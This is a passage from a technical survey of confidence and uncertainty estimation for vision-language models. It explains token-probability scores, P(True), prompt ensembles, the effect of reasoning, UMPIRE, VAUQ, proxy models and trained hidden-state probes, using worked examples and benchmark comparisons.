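| Geometric mean | 0.67 | 0.60 | "Mostly yellow" |
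| Perplexity | 1.49 | 1.67 | "Mostly yellow" |
| Mean token entropy | 0.51 | 0.67 | "Mostly yellow" |

### Long answers and alternative wordings

A sequence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a probability of 0.60, while a sequence of forty such tokens has a probability of 0.13. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.95 in both cases, so it does not penalise length.

Length normalization can overstate confidence in an answer because it averages the key word's probability with those of words that are easy to predict. In "The banana is yellow", the first three words might have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, and "yellow" a probability of 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.83, well above the probability of the only word that answers the question.

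Sequence probability also falls when the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to "Yellow", 0.3 to "It's yellow", 0.1 to "Bright yellow" and 0.1 to "Green". It puts 0.9 on answers that mean yellow, but the score for "Yellow" is only 0.5. *Selective "Selective Prediction"* (Srinivasan, Hessel and colleagues, 2024) cites this effect, called surface form competition, as a reason the product of token probabilities can severely underestimate confidence. Length normalization does not correct it here, because "Yellow" is a single token.

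A developer can avoid both problems by requiring a fixed format, such as an option letter or "yes" or "no". Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, accordingly describe confidence from token probabilities as needing little computation but largely limited to questions with a closed set of answers.

### P(True)

P(True) turns any answer into a question with a closed set of answers, by asking the model whether the answer is correct.

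1. **Get an answer.** Send the image and question, and save the reply, here "Mostly yellow".
2. **Show the answer to the model.** Send the image, the question and the saved answer in a new prompt. The version that Khanmohammadi and colleagues used asks, "Is the proposed answer correct?" It offers "A) no" and "B) yes" and tells the model to reply with one letter.
3. **Read two logits.** A logit is the raw number the model computes for a token before the softmax function turns all of them into probabilities. Take the logits of the two options at the first position of the reply.
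4. **Compare them.** Apply the softmax function to these two logits alone:

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the logits are 1 for "no" and 3 for "yes", the score is $e^3/(e^3+e^1)$, or about 0.88. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 11 and 13 would give the same score. Log-probabilities work equally well because they differ by the same amount as the logits. A difference of 1.4 in either direction puts the score above 0.8 or below 0.2, and most of the P(True) scores that Khanmohammadi and colleagues recorded fell in those ranges.

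The comparison ignores every other token. If the model gave most of its probability to "The", 0.002 to "yes" and 0.001 to "no", the score would be 0.67, although neither answer was likely. A developer should therefore check that the two options together have most of the probability.

The score also depends on which token variants of each letter the program reads. Suppose the logit of 3 in the example belongs to "B" with a space in front, and plain "B" has a logit of 0. A program that reads only plain "B" would compare 0 with 1 and report 0.27 instead of 0.88. Khanmohammadi and colleagues collect the variants of each letter and keep the highest logit. Adding the variants' probabilities instead can give a different score. If two variants of "yes" each have a logit of 3 and "no" has one variant with a logit of 1, keeping the highest gives 0.88 and adding gives 0.94.

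The wording of the check can also change the result. Srinivasan and colleagues asked for "yes" or "no" instead of letters. A model may be biased towards one of the words or letters whatever the answer, and this bias adds to the logit difference. If it adds 2 to every difference, an answer that should get 0.50 gets 0.88, and one that should get 0.88 gets 0.98. A constant bias harms only calibration, but one that varies from question to question also harms discrimination.

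With lettered options, a developer can cancel a bias toward one letter by asking twice, first with "yes" as option B and then as option A, and averaging the two differences between "yes" and "no". If the true difference is 2 and the model is biased toward B by 1, the two prompts give 3 and 1, which average to 2. This requires a second call and does not correct a bias toward the word "yes".

### Prompt Ensembles

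Prompt Ensembles averages token probabilities over several wordings of the same prompt. Zollo and Zemel (2025) developed it in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* for models that control robots, because rewording an instruction can change the model's confidence even when the meaning stays the same. Averaging is meant to cancel this noise. The robot carries out only the actions predicted for the original instruction, and the system uses the rephrased instructions only to compute the confidence score.

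Khanmohammadi and colleagues adapted the method to questions about images.

1. **Write ten paraphrases.** A separate language model, gpt-5-mini, rewords the question. Its instructions require that a yes-or-no question stay one, that medical terms remain correct, and that answer options keep their wording and order.
2. **Answer all eleven questions.** The vision-language model answers the original and each paraphrase with the same image, always choosing the most probable token.
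3. **Score each answer.** Take the geometric mean of its token probabilities.
4. **Average.** The confidence in the original answer is the ordinary mean of the eleven scores:

$$c_{\text{PE}}=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=0}^{10}c^{(i)}$$

The formula doesn't compare the answers. Suppose six wordings produce "yellow" and five produce "green", each with a probability of 0.9. Prompt Ensembles gives "yellow" a confidence of 0.9, although only 55% of the answers are "yellow". The method detects sensitivity to wording only if the token probabilities fall when the answer changes.

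A developer with an open model could instead compute the probability of the original answer, "yellow", under every wording. If that probability is 0.9 for six wordings and 0.05 for the other five, the average is 0.51, which reflects the disagreement. This version needs no more model runs than the original, but it requires software that can score a given text as well as generate text.

Neither P(True) nor Prompt Ensembles ranked answers well in the tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, with average AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.60.

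### A comparison from 2024

Earlier results were more favourable to asking the model to check its own answer. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted a calibrated score for a system that asks follow-up questions about an image when the first answer is doubtful. They compared three candidates on the open 2023 models BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5: the product of the token probabilities, their arithmetic mean (0.70 for "Mostly yellow"), and self-prompting, which works like P(True) but compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

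They measured calibration error on 5,000 questions from A-OKVQA, a set that requires common sense and outside knowledge. They also tested a version of self-prompting corrected with 12,000 further labelled questions. Self-prompting had the lowest calibration error on the two BLIP models, with or without the correction. On LLaVA-1.5, the mean token probability had the lowest error.

The comparison measured only calibration, so it gives little evidence about which score ranks answers best. The 5,000 questions also came from A-OKVQA's training set, and both InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 had been trained on A-OKVQA, so their calibration may be worse on new questions. Still, the best-calibrated score differed between models, which gives developers a reason to test several scores on the model they plan to use.

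### Combining token probability with stated confidence

Dang and colleagues combine token probabilities with the model's stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. They apply the softmax function to the log-probabilities of the option labels so that the probabilities sum to 1, then compute five features from these probabilities and the percentages the model states.

Suppose the options for the banana's color are yellow, green and brown, with token probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model's stated confidence in yellow is 95%.

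| Feature | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the chosen option | p | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence in that option | s | 0.95 |
| Agreement between the two | exp(−(p − s)²/τ) | 0.29 |
| Lead over the second most probable option | 0.6 − 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Negative entropy of the options | Σ p ln p | −0.90 |

The constant τ controls how quickly agreement falls as the two numbers move apart, and the example sets it to 0.1. The first three features are transformed with the log-odds function, ln(z/(1 − z)), which spreads out values close to 0 and 1. A logistic regression fitted to labelled answers then weights the five features, and a final shift makes the average score equal the model's accuracy.

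A higher stated confidence can lower the combined score even though none of the weights can be negative, because agreement may fall at the same time. The two signals agree perfectly when the stated confidence for yellow is 60%, but agreement drops to 0.29 when it is 95%. The fitted weights determine whether the higher stated confidence makes up for the lower agreement.

Dang and colleagues tested five open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on six benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

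| Benchmark | ECE, token | ECE, stated | ECE, combined | AUROC, token | AUROC, stated | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general skills) | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| MMStar (hard visual reasoning) | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| ConBench (consistency) | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
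| AI2D (diagrams) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| MMMU-Pro (university level) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Token probability ranked this model's answers better than stated confidence did on every benchmark except MMMU-Pro, where stated confidence was clearly better. The combined score stayed within 0.02 of the better signal on all of them, which is useful because a developer may not know in advance which signal will work on a new task.

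Combining the two signals rarely improved much on the better one. Across the five open models and the benchmarks other than MMMU-Pro, the combined score had a higher AUROC in 13 of 25 cases, mostly by less than 0.01. On MMMU-Pro it could be much worse. For InternVL3.5-8B, its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence alone, even though ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

Some of the improvement in ECE comes from fitting the combined score to labelled answers rather than from combining the signals, since the token and stated scores were left uncorrected. Byun and colleagues found that fitting a simple correction to stated confidence alone removes most of its calibration error, so a fairer test would correct all three scores before comparing them.

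One of the most striking results in the comparison, an ECE of 0.55 for GPT-4o's token probabilities on AI2D, is probably an error. Dang and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of the task, but their two precision–recall figures for that test imply that GPT-4o answered about 21% of the questions correctly, which is worse than random guessing among four options. The same calculation gives 76% to 82% for the open models. A mismatch between option labels and answers would explain GPT-4o's result better than a failure of token probabilities.

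### When the model reasons before answering

All these token scores rely on the model's uncertainty still being present when it writes the answer. If the model reasons at length first, it may have settled on an answer before that point. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning*. For example, after the reasoning text "the skin is bright, so the banana must be yellow", the answer "yellow" is easy to predict whether or not the banana is yellow.

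Let x be the image and question, r the reasoning and a the answer. The probability an estimator reads is P(a | x, r), which depends on one particular line of reasoning. The overall probability of the answer averages over all the reasoning the model might have written:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

Suppose 60% of the possible lines of reasoning conclude "yellow" and 40% conclude "green", and the model then writes its conclusion with a probability of 0.99. After reasoning that concludes "yellow", the token probability of "yellow" is 0.99, but its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60.

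Welch and colleagues tested the effect on four open models, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. The tasks were visual mathematics, university-level problems, questions that need outside knowledge and, as a control, recognising cat and dog breeds. Token scores were often the best at ranking answers when the models did not reason, but their rankings became substantially worse with reasoning, even where accuracy improved. The drop was larger for a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason. The length of the reasoning does not explain the drop, because longer reasoning came with lower confidence on average.

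Agreement among ten sampled answers stayed reliable and often improved, because each sample follows its own line of reasoning. In the banana example, about six in ten samples would say "yellow". Sampling helps only if the score compares the answers. Welch and colleagues also tested sampled sequence entropy, which averages the negative log-probabilities of K sampled answers:

$$H=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln P\bigl(a^{(k)}\mid x,r^{(k)}\bigr)$$

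If six sampled answers are "yellow" and four are "green", each with a probability of 0.99, H is 0.01, which indicates near certainty. A yes-or-no check similar to P(True) gave mixed results.

Measuring agreement between sampled answers requires many more tokens when each sample includes reasoning. Byun and colleagues counted about 29 generated tokens for ten short answers to a closed medical question and about 1,460 for ten answers with reasoning.

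The token scores degrade more in some models than in others. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, tested four models on 1,000 of the hardest POPE questions about object presence. The table shows how well entropy separated correct "yes" answers from incorrect ones.

| Model | AUROC, entropy of the answer | AUROC, entropy of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (no reasoning) | 0.90 | – |
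| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3-8B, when it reasoned | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Answer entropy was no better than chance on the Thinking version of Qwen, but it still worked on GLM. The estimates are rough, since they are based on 51 wrong "yes" answers for the Instruct model, 34 and 35 for the two Thinking models, and 17 for InternVL3. All the models had 8 or 9 billion parameters and always chose the most probable token, so larger models or random sampling might give different results.

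The average entropy of the reasoning text is a possible replacement, because it measures how uncertain the model's token predictions are before it gives an answer. The length of the reasoning is a simpler signal and needs only black-box access if the interface shows the full text. On all the POPE questions that Qwen's Thinking version answered with a clear "yes" or "no", length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.64 for reasoning entropy and 0.55 for answer entropy. On HallusionBench, a harder set with illusions and edited images, reasoning entropy was best at 0.77, compared with 0.63 for length.

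On POPE, these signals did not make up for the accuracy lost through reasoning. The Thinking model gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions. Withholding those responses raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 91.1%. Also withholding the fifth of the remaining answers with the longest reasoning raised it to 93.8% and left 63% of the questions answered. The Instruct model reached 96.7% accuracy when its answers were filtered by answer entropy to the same share of questions.

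## Internal signals used without training

White-box access exposes the model's internal vectors and attention weights, and lets users hide parts of the image while the model runs. This provides three signals that need no training on labeled answers: how widely sampled answers spread in the model's own embedding space, how much attention weight the model places on the image when answering, and how much the output changes when some visual tokens are removed. Spread is another measure of agreement among repeated answers. The other two signals might also detect when a model keeps answering "yellow" because it has ignored the photograph, which agreement alone cannot reveal.

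### The spread of sampled answers

Semantic entropy needs a separate language model to decide which sampled answers mean the same thing. With white-box access, an estimator can instead use the hidden state at the end of each answer as an embedding of that answer, since answers with similar meanings should have similar embeddings.

EigenScore, originally a method for text-only models, works this way. It samples K answers, takes an embedding of each and computes the covariance matrix, which describes how the embeddings vary together. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, give the score as

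$$s_{\text{Eigen}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln\lambda_i,$$

where the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure the spread in different directions. A higher score means more varied answers and more uncertainty. The formula does not use the probability that the model gave to each answer.

### UMPIRE

Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, combine the spread of the embeddings with those probabilities. Their method has four steps.

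1. **Sample.** Draw k answers to the same image and question at a temperature of 1.
2. **Embed.** Take the final-layer hidden state at the end marker of each answer and scale it to length 1. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ.
3. **Weight.** Compute the probability $p_i$ of each whole answer and give the answer an incoherence weight $c_i=\exp(\alpha(1-p_i))$. Improbable answers get larger weights. The constant α controls how much the probabilities matter.
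4. **Measure the volume.** Multiply each embedding by its weight and compute the volume that the resulting vectors span.

With the weights on the diagonal of a matrix C, the score is

$$V=\frac{1}{2k}\ln\det\bigl[C(\Phi\Phi^{\top}+\epsilon I)C\bigr],$$

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. The entries of ΦΦᵀ are the cosine similarities between pairs of answers. The determinant is the square of the spanned volume, so it grows when the vectors point in different directions and when improbable answers make them longer.

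The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so the score splits into two terms:

$$V=\underbrace{\frac{1}{2k}\ln\det(\Phi\Phi^{\top}+\epsilon I)}_{U}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)}_{Q}$$

U is the semantic volume, which depends only on the embeddings. Q depends only on the probabilities.

Suppose the model gives two answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of s. Ignoring ε, the determinant is 1 − s², so U = ¼ ln(1 − s²). If the answers are "yellow" and "golden", with a similarity of 0.9, U is about −0.42. If the similarity is only 0.1, U rises to about −0.003, which means more uncertainty.

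For the half-ripe banana, "yellow" has a probability of 0.6, "green" 0.3 and "brown" 0.1. If the two samples are "yellow" and "green", Q is (0.4 + 0.7)/2 = 0.55. With more samples, Q approaches the quadratic entropy,

$$1-\sum_y p(y)^2=1-(0.36+0.09+0.01)=0.54,$$

which is the chance that two independently drawn answers differ.

Lau and colleagues set α without labels by choosing the value that gives U and αQ the same typical size on a sample of questions. For long answers, whose probabilities are all close to zero, they replace $p_i$ with the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

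Each term can catch errors that the other misses. In one example from the paper, the model wrongly answers "10" to a counting question, and the samples include "6", "7" and "8". The embeddings of these digits are close together, so U is low, but the probability is spread over many numbers, so Q is high. In another, the model misreads a "No Littering" sign as "Parking" with high probability, so Q is low. But the embeddings of samples such as "Traffic", "Dump" and "Truck" are far apart, so U is high.

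The small constant ε strongly affects U. Two identical answers have a similarity of 1, so without ε the determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the value Lau and colleagues used for EigenScore, two identical answers give a U of about −4.4. U changes by about 4 between identical and similar answers, but by only about 0.4 between similar and very different ones. For short answers, which often repeat word for word, U may depend mostly on how many distinct strings the samples contain.

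### How well UMPIRE ranks answers

Lau and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-13B on five sets of image questions, including mathematics problems and radiology scans, with 50 samples per question.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| UMPIRE | 0.804 |
| EigenScore | 0.792 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.677 |
| Neighbourhood consistency | 0.672 |

UMPIRE's lead over EigenScore is small, but it appears on all five image sets. Across these sets and three more with audio or video, UMPIRE's probability term, Q, had an average AUROC of 0.813 on its own, compared with 0.797 for its hidden-state term, U, and 0.812 for the two combined. Q needs only the sampled answers and their probabilities, so a user with grey-box access could rank answers just as well without hidden states. Adding U mainly made the error rate rise more steadily with the score.

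With two samples per question, UMPIRE had an average AUROC of 0.77 on three of the image sets, compared with 0.60 for the probability of a single answer. This gap is surprisingly large, because for a one-word answer both scores come from the same distribution. The temperature may explain it. Lau and colleagues generated the single answer at a temperature of 0.01, which turns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 into almost exactly 1 and 0. If their software reported probabilities after applying the temperature, nearly every answer would have had a probability close to 1. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against using a single token probability.

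Lau and colleagues also tested whether each score uses the image. They kept the model's answers to 3,000 questions fixed and recomputed the scores after adding noise to the image, replacing it with a black one or removing it. A score that uses the image should rank the answers less well after these changes. The AUROC of UMPIRE and length-normalized entropy fell, that of semantic entropy fell less, and that of EigenScore barely changed. EigenScore still depends on the image indirectly, because the model had the image when it wrote the answers, but the spread of those answers hardly changes when the image is altered or removed. UMPIRE's volume term measures the same kind of spread, so UMPIRE's sensitivity to the image probably comes from Q.

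Despite this sensitivity, UMPIRE may still miss an answer that ignores the photograph because, like the other scores based on resampling, it relies on variation among the answers. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot detect an error that the model repeats with high probability, because U and Q are then both low.

### Attention to the image

A natural way to look for such errors is to measure how much the answer draws on the image. For every token it generates, each attention head in each layer divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier positions. The summed visual attention ratio, or SVAR, adds up the share that falls on visual tokens. Researchers developed it to check whether objects named in a description are really in the picture. Park and colleagues apply it to whole answers, a version that Wang and colleagues call Response SVAR:

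$$\text{SVAR}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\;\sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\;\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}A^{(\ell,h)}(y_j,v_i)$$

Here A is the attention weight from answer token $y_j$ to visual token $v_i$ at head h of layer ℓ. The formula averages over the M answer tokens and the H heads, then sums over layers 5 to 18. If 30% of the attention falls on the image in each of these 14 layers, SVAR is 4.2. The uncertainty score is the negative of SVAR.

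Response SVAR requires almost no computation, but it ranked answers poorly. Park and colleagues tested it with four models on four datasets, and its average AUROC over the 16 combinations was 0.48, about the same as guessing. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, it was 0.29, so wrong answers tended to have more attention on the image than correct ones. One reason may be that hard questions require more attention to the image. A model can also attend to the right part of the image and still misinterpret it, as one of Park and colleagues' examples shows.

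### VAUQ: hiding the part of the image that matters

Hiding visual tokens shows more directly than measuring attention whether the output depends on those tokens. Park and colleagues' VAUQ method uses attention only to decide which tokens to hide.

1. **Answer.** Generate an answer in the usual way and compute the mean token entropy H with the full image.
2. **Find the important patches.** Add up the attention from the answer tokens to each visual token over all heads in the middle and later layers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B these are layers 10 to 25. The top K% of visual tokens form the core region.
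3. **Hide them.** Block attention to the core region and run the same answer through the model again to get a second entropy, $H_{\text{masked}}$.
4. **Combine.** The uncertainty is

$$s_{\text{VAUQ}}=H-\alpha\,(H_{\text{masked}}-H).$$

Park and colleagues call the difference in brackets the Image-Information Score. It is large when hiding the core region greatly lowers the model's confidence in its answer.

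Suppose H is 0.3 for "yellow", and α is 0.6. If hiding the banana raises the entropy to 1.2, the uncertainty is 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.24. If the entropy rises only to 0.35, the banana contributed little to the answer, and the uncertainty is 0.27. Mean token entropy alone would give both answers the same score.

VAUQ does not need repeated answers to the same question. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it took 0.73 seconds per question, compared with 7.05 for semantic entropy. Its average AUROC over the same 16 combinations of model and dataset was 0.74, compared with 0.69 for VL-Uncertainty, 0.67 for semantic entropy and 0.65 for EigenScore.

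The clearest evidence for VAUQ comes from ViLP, a dataset that pairs each question with factual pictures, which match common knowledge (a yellow banana, for example), and counterfactual pictures, which contradict it. The table gives AUROCs for the two parts of VAUQ's score and for the two combined.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B, factual | LLaVA-1.5-7B, counterfactual | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, factual | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, counterfactual |
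|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Image-Information Score | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| VAUQ | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Entropy was slightly worse than guessing on counterfactual pictures, while the Image-Information Score still helped. VAUQ kept most of that benefit and lost almost nothing on factual pictures, even though many questions about them can be answered correctly without the image. The improvement over entropy should be smaller in everyday use, where counterfactual pictures are rare.

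Choosing the right region to hide also helps modestly. Park and colleagues tested four masks on LLaVA using VisualCoT, a dataset in which boxes mark the evidence for each answer. AUROC was 0.733 when they hid random parts of the image, 0.752 when they blanked the whole image, 0.778 when they used the attention-based mask and 0.786 when they hid the marked box. The masks ranked in the same order on the two other models. Wang and colleagues also found that the attention-based mask beat a random one of equal size on problematic inputs. Attention can miss part of the evidence when a picture contains several prominent objects.

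Blanking the whole image does not require attention weights, so this version needs only grey-box access. The interface must score a fixed answer and return the full probability distribution at every token, which is easy with an open model but not with most paid interfaces.

VAUQ requires no training, but Park and colleagues chose its two settings, α and K, separately for each dataset to get the best AUROC on held-out questions, which requires labelled answers. The chosen values varied widely. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, α was 2.0 for CV-Bench, which tests spatial relations and counting, and 0.1 for MM-Vet and VisualCoT. At 0.1, the score is mostly plain entropy, which the main comparison does not include as a baseline. In at least one case, the settings carried over to another dataset. With values chosen on MM-Vet, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.723 on CV-Bench, compared with 0.732 with values chosen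 for CV-Bench.

### Dropout Decoding: uncertainty in the visual tokens

Visual tokens can provide an uncertainty score before the model writes anything. *From Uncertainty to Trust* (Fang, Yang et al., 2024) converts the final-layer hidden state at each visual token into probabilities over the vocabulary, as if the model were about to write a word there. For example, "Berlin" might get a high probability at a patch showing a map, and "the" at a patch of plain background.

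Let $q_i$ be the distribution at visual token i and $\bar q$ the average over all N visual tokens. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal H(\bar q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bigl[\mathcal H(q_i)+\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,\bar q)\bigr]$$

The entropy $\mathcal H(q_i)$ is high when the patch's probabilities are spread over many words. Fang and colleagues call this aleatoric uncertainty, meaning uncertainty in the data. The divergence is high when the patch's word probabilities differ from those of the rest of the image, which they call epistemic uncertainty, meaning gaps in the model's knowledge. For example, if one patch gives "yellow" 0.9 and "the" 0.1, and another gives the reverse, each has an entropy of 0.33 and a divergence of 0.37. These add up to 0.69, the entropy of the equally weighted average of the two distributions.

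Fang and colleagues use the divergence to improve answers rather than to score them. Their method, Dropout Decoding, makes several copies of the input, removes a different selection of high-divergence visual tokens from each, and chooses every word by a vote among the model's predictions from these copies. Wang and colleagues turn the two parts into uncertainty scores by averaging each over the visual tokens.

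These scores have a basic weakness as estimates of confidence. In the models that Fang and colleagues used, the visual tokens come before the question, so their hidden states cannot depend on it. A photograph of a banana in front of a kettle gets the same score whether the user asks about the banana's colour or the kettle's brand. It is also unclear whether high or low divergence should count as uncertainty. Fang and colleagues found that high divergence often marks the most informative patches, and in tests by Wang and colleagues, the average divergence was usually lower for problematic inputs than for clean ones.

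### Proxy models

Closed models do not expose hidden states, but a user can run their answers through an open proxy model and use its hidden states instead. Lau and colleagues applied UMPIRE to GPT-4o this way. They sampled 50 answers per question from GPT-4o and ran each one, with its image and question, through LLaVA-1.5-13B. They then computed the score as usual from LLaVA's embeddings and probabilities. This method requires only black-box access to the closed model and the hardware to run the open one.

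On 3,000 general questions from VQAv2, this gave an AUROC of 0.890 for GPT-4o's answers. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 0.893, and Llama 3.2 11B Vision scored 0.839. With LLaVA-1.5-13B as the proxy, UMPIRE also ranked answers better than GPT-4o's stated confidence and a text-only version of semantic entropy on all three datasets Lau and colleagues tried. The VQAv2 results may overstate how well LLaVA works as a proxy, because its training data includes questions from that dataset. Lau and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer, so LLaVA's probabilities may partly reflect whether GPT-4o worded its answer the way the dataset does.

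To measure what is lost by using a proxy, Lau and colleagues also used six other models as proxies to score answers from an open model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, and compared the results with LLaVA's own score. To compute ECE, they rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 without using labels.

| Model that computes the score | AUROC, U | AUROC, Q | AUROC, UMPIRE | ECE, UMPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B itself | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.876 | 0.026 |
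| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.859 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.861 | 0.836 | 0.863 | 0.112 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.845 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.860 | 0.803 | 0.843 | 0.130 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 0.863 | 0.759 | 0.840 | 0.171 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.863 | 0.724 | 0.840 | 0.206 |

With a proxy, AUROC stayed between 0.840 and 0.875, compared with 0.876 for the model's own score, while ECE rose as much as eightfold. The volume term, U, hardly depends on the proxy. Lau and colleagues attribute this to similarities in how capable models represent meaning. A simpler explanation is that U mostly reflects the number of different answers, which doesn't change with the model used to embed them.

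Q changes because it now compares two models. If the target model gives its answers probabilities P(y) and the proxy gives them P′(y), the expected value of Q is

$$1-\sum_y P(y)\,P'(y),$$

which is the chance that an answer from the target differs from one drawn from the proxy. Suppose the target always answers "yellow", so its own Q is 0. If the proxy gives "yellow" a probability of only 0.2, Q becomes 0.8, although the target has no doubt at all.

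Calibration degrades more than ranking because a proxy can give low probabilities to most of the target's answers, right or wrong. Q is then close to 1 for most answers, so a high score no longer means that an error is likely. The ranking is partly preserved, with help from U. A small set of labelled answers can correct most of the calibration error.

U alone ranked answers better than the full score with four of the six proxies. A developer whose proxy differs greatly from the closed model might therefore do better to leave Q out, although including Q helps when the model scores its own answers.

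In principle, one could also use a proxy model to compute VAUQ or Response SVAR on a closed model's answers. The result would show whether the proxy needs the image to predict a word such as "yellow", which is weak evidence about whether the closed model used the image to produce that word.

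## Classifiers trained on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes one or more hidden states from the vision-language model and outputs the probability that the model's answer is correct. It is trained on answers labeled right or wrong, whereas UMPIRE and VAUQ use fixed formulas to turn internal signals into a score.

### How to train a probe

1. **Run the model.** Put several thousand questions with known answers to the model, together with their images, and save its answers.
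2. **Mark the answers.** Label each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. **Store a hidden state.** For each question, save the vector at a chosen layer and position, such as the last position of the prompt.
4. **Train the classifier.** Fit it to predict the label from the vector, and leave the vision-language model's weights unchanged. Hold back some questions to choose the classifier's size and decide when to stop training.
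5. **Score new answers.** Read the hidden state at the same layer and position, and pass it through the classifier.

The simplest classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state **h** by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

$$c=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln c for a correct answer and −ln(1 − c) for an incorrect one. A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Most of the probes described here instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network whose intermediate layers let it detect patterns that a single weighted sum would miss.

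One common training choice harms calibration. Khanmohammadi and colleagues weight the loss so that correct and incorrect answers count equally overall. If 70% of the training answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight w of 3/7. For a group of answers of which a fraction p is correct, the score that minimises the weighted loss is

$$c=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

This gives 0.5 for a group that is 70% correct and 0.79 for one that is 90% correct, so the weighting pushes the probe towards underconfidence. The stopping rule can offset some of this, because it keeps the version of the probe that scores highest on 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE) on held-out questions. A developer can also leave out the weights or recalibrate the finished probe.

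### Designs from text-only models

The four trained baselines in the comparison by Khanmohammadi and colleagues all began as methods for text-only models.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced **P(I Know)**. It added an extra output, called a value head, to a language model and trained it to predict, at the final token, whether the model could answer a question. The paper also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains. In the version for images, a separate MLP reads the final-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt. The original paper gives no classifier size for vision-language models, so Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched for the best settings for each model.

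**SAPLMA**, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, judges whether a statement is true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they ran true and false statements through two 32-layer language models and trained a separate classifier on each of five layers. They trained on five topics and tested on a sixth, so that the classifier could not succeed just by learning facts about one topic. The original version gives the model only the statement and reads the hidden state at its end. This works for "Bananas are yellow" but not for the answer "Yellow", whose correctness depends on the image and question. The version for images therefore runs the prompt, image and answer through the model together and reads the hidden state at the last position of the answer.

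SAPLMA did not consistently outperform P(I Know), even though it also uses the answer. On test questions of the same kind as the training questions, SAPLMA had the higher AUROC on Qwen3-VL-8B (0.80 against 0.78) and DeepSeek-VL2 (0.76 against 0.74). P(I Know) was about level on LLaVA-NeXT-13B and well ahead on InternVL3.5-14B (0.77 against 0.67). Using the answer gave SAPLMA little advantage because the models always chose the most probable token. SAPLMA also kept its published settings.

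**InternalInspector**, from *InternalInspector I²* (2024), uses hidden states from every layer, on the theory that no single layer holds all the evidence. The version that Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested stacks the attention, feed-forward and output states like a colour image, with one row per layer, one column per number in the vector and one channel per kind of state. An image-recognition network, ResNet18, then compresses the stack. Training combines cross-entropy with a contrastive loss, which pulls the compressed versions of correct answers together and pushes them away from those of incorrect ones. A weakness of this design is that ResNet18 detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring columns here have no special relationship because the order of the numbers in a hidden state is arbitrary.

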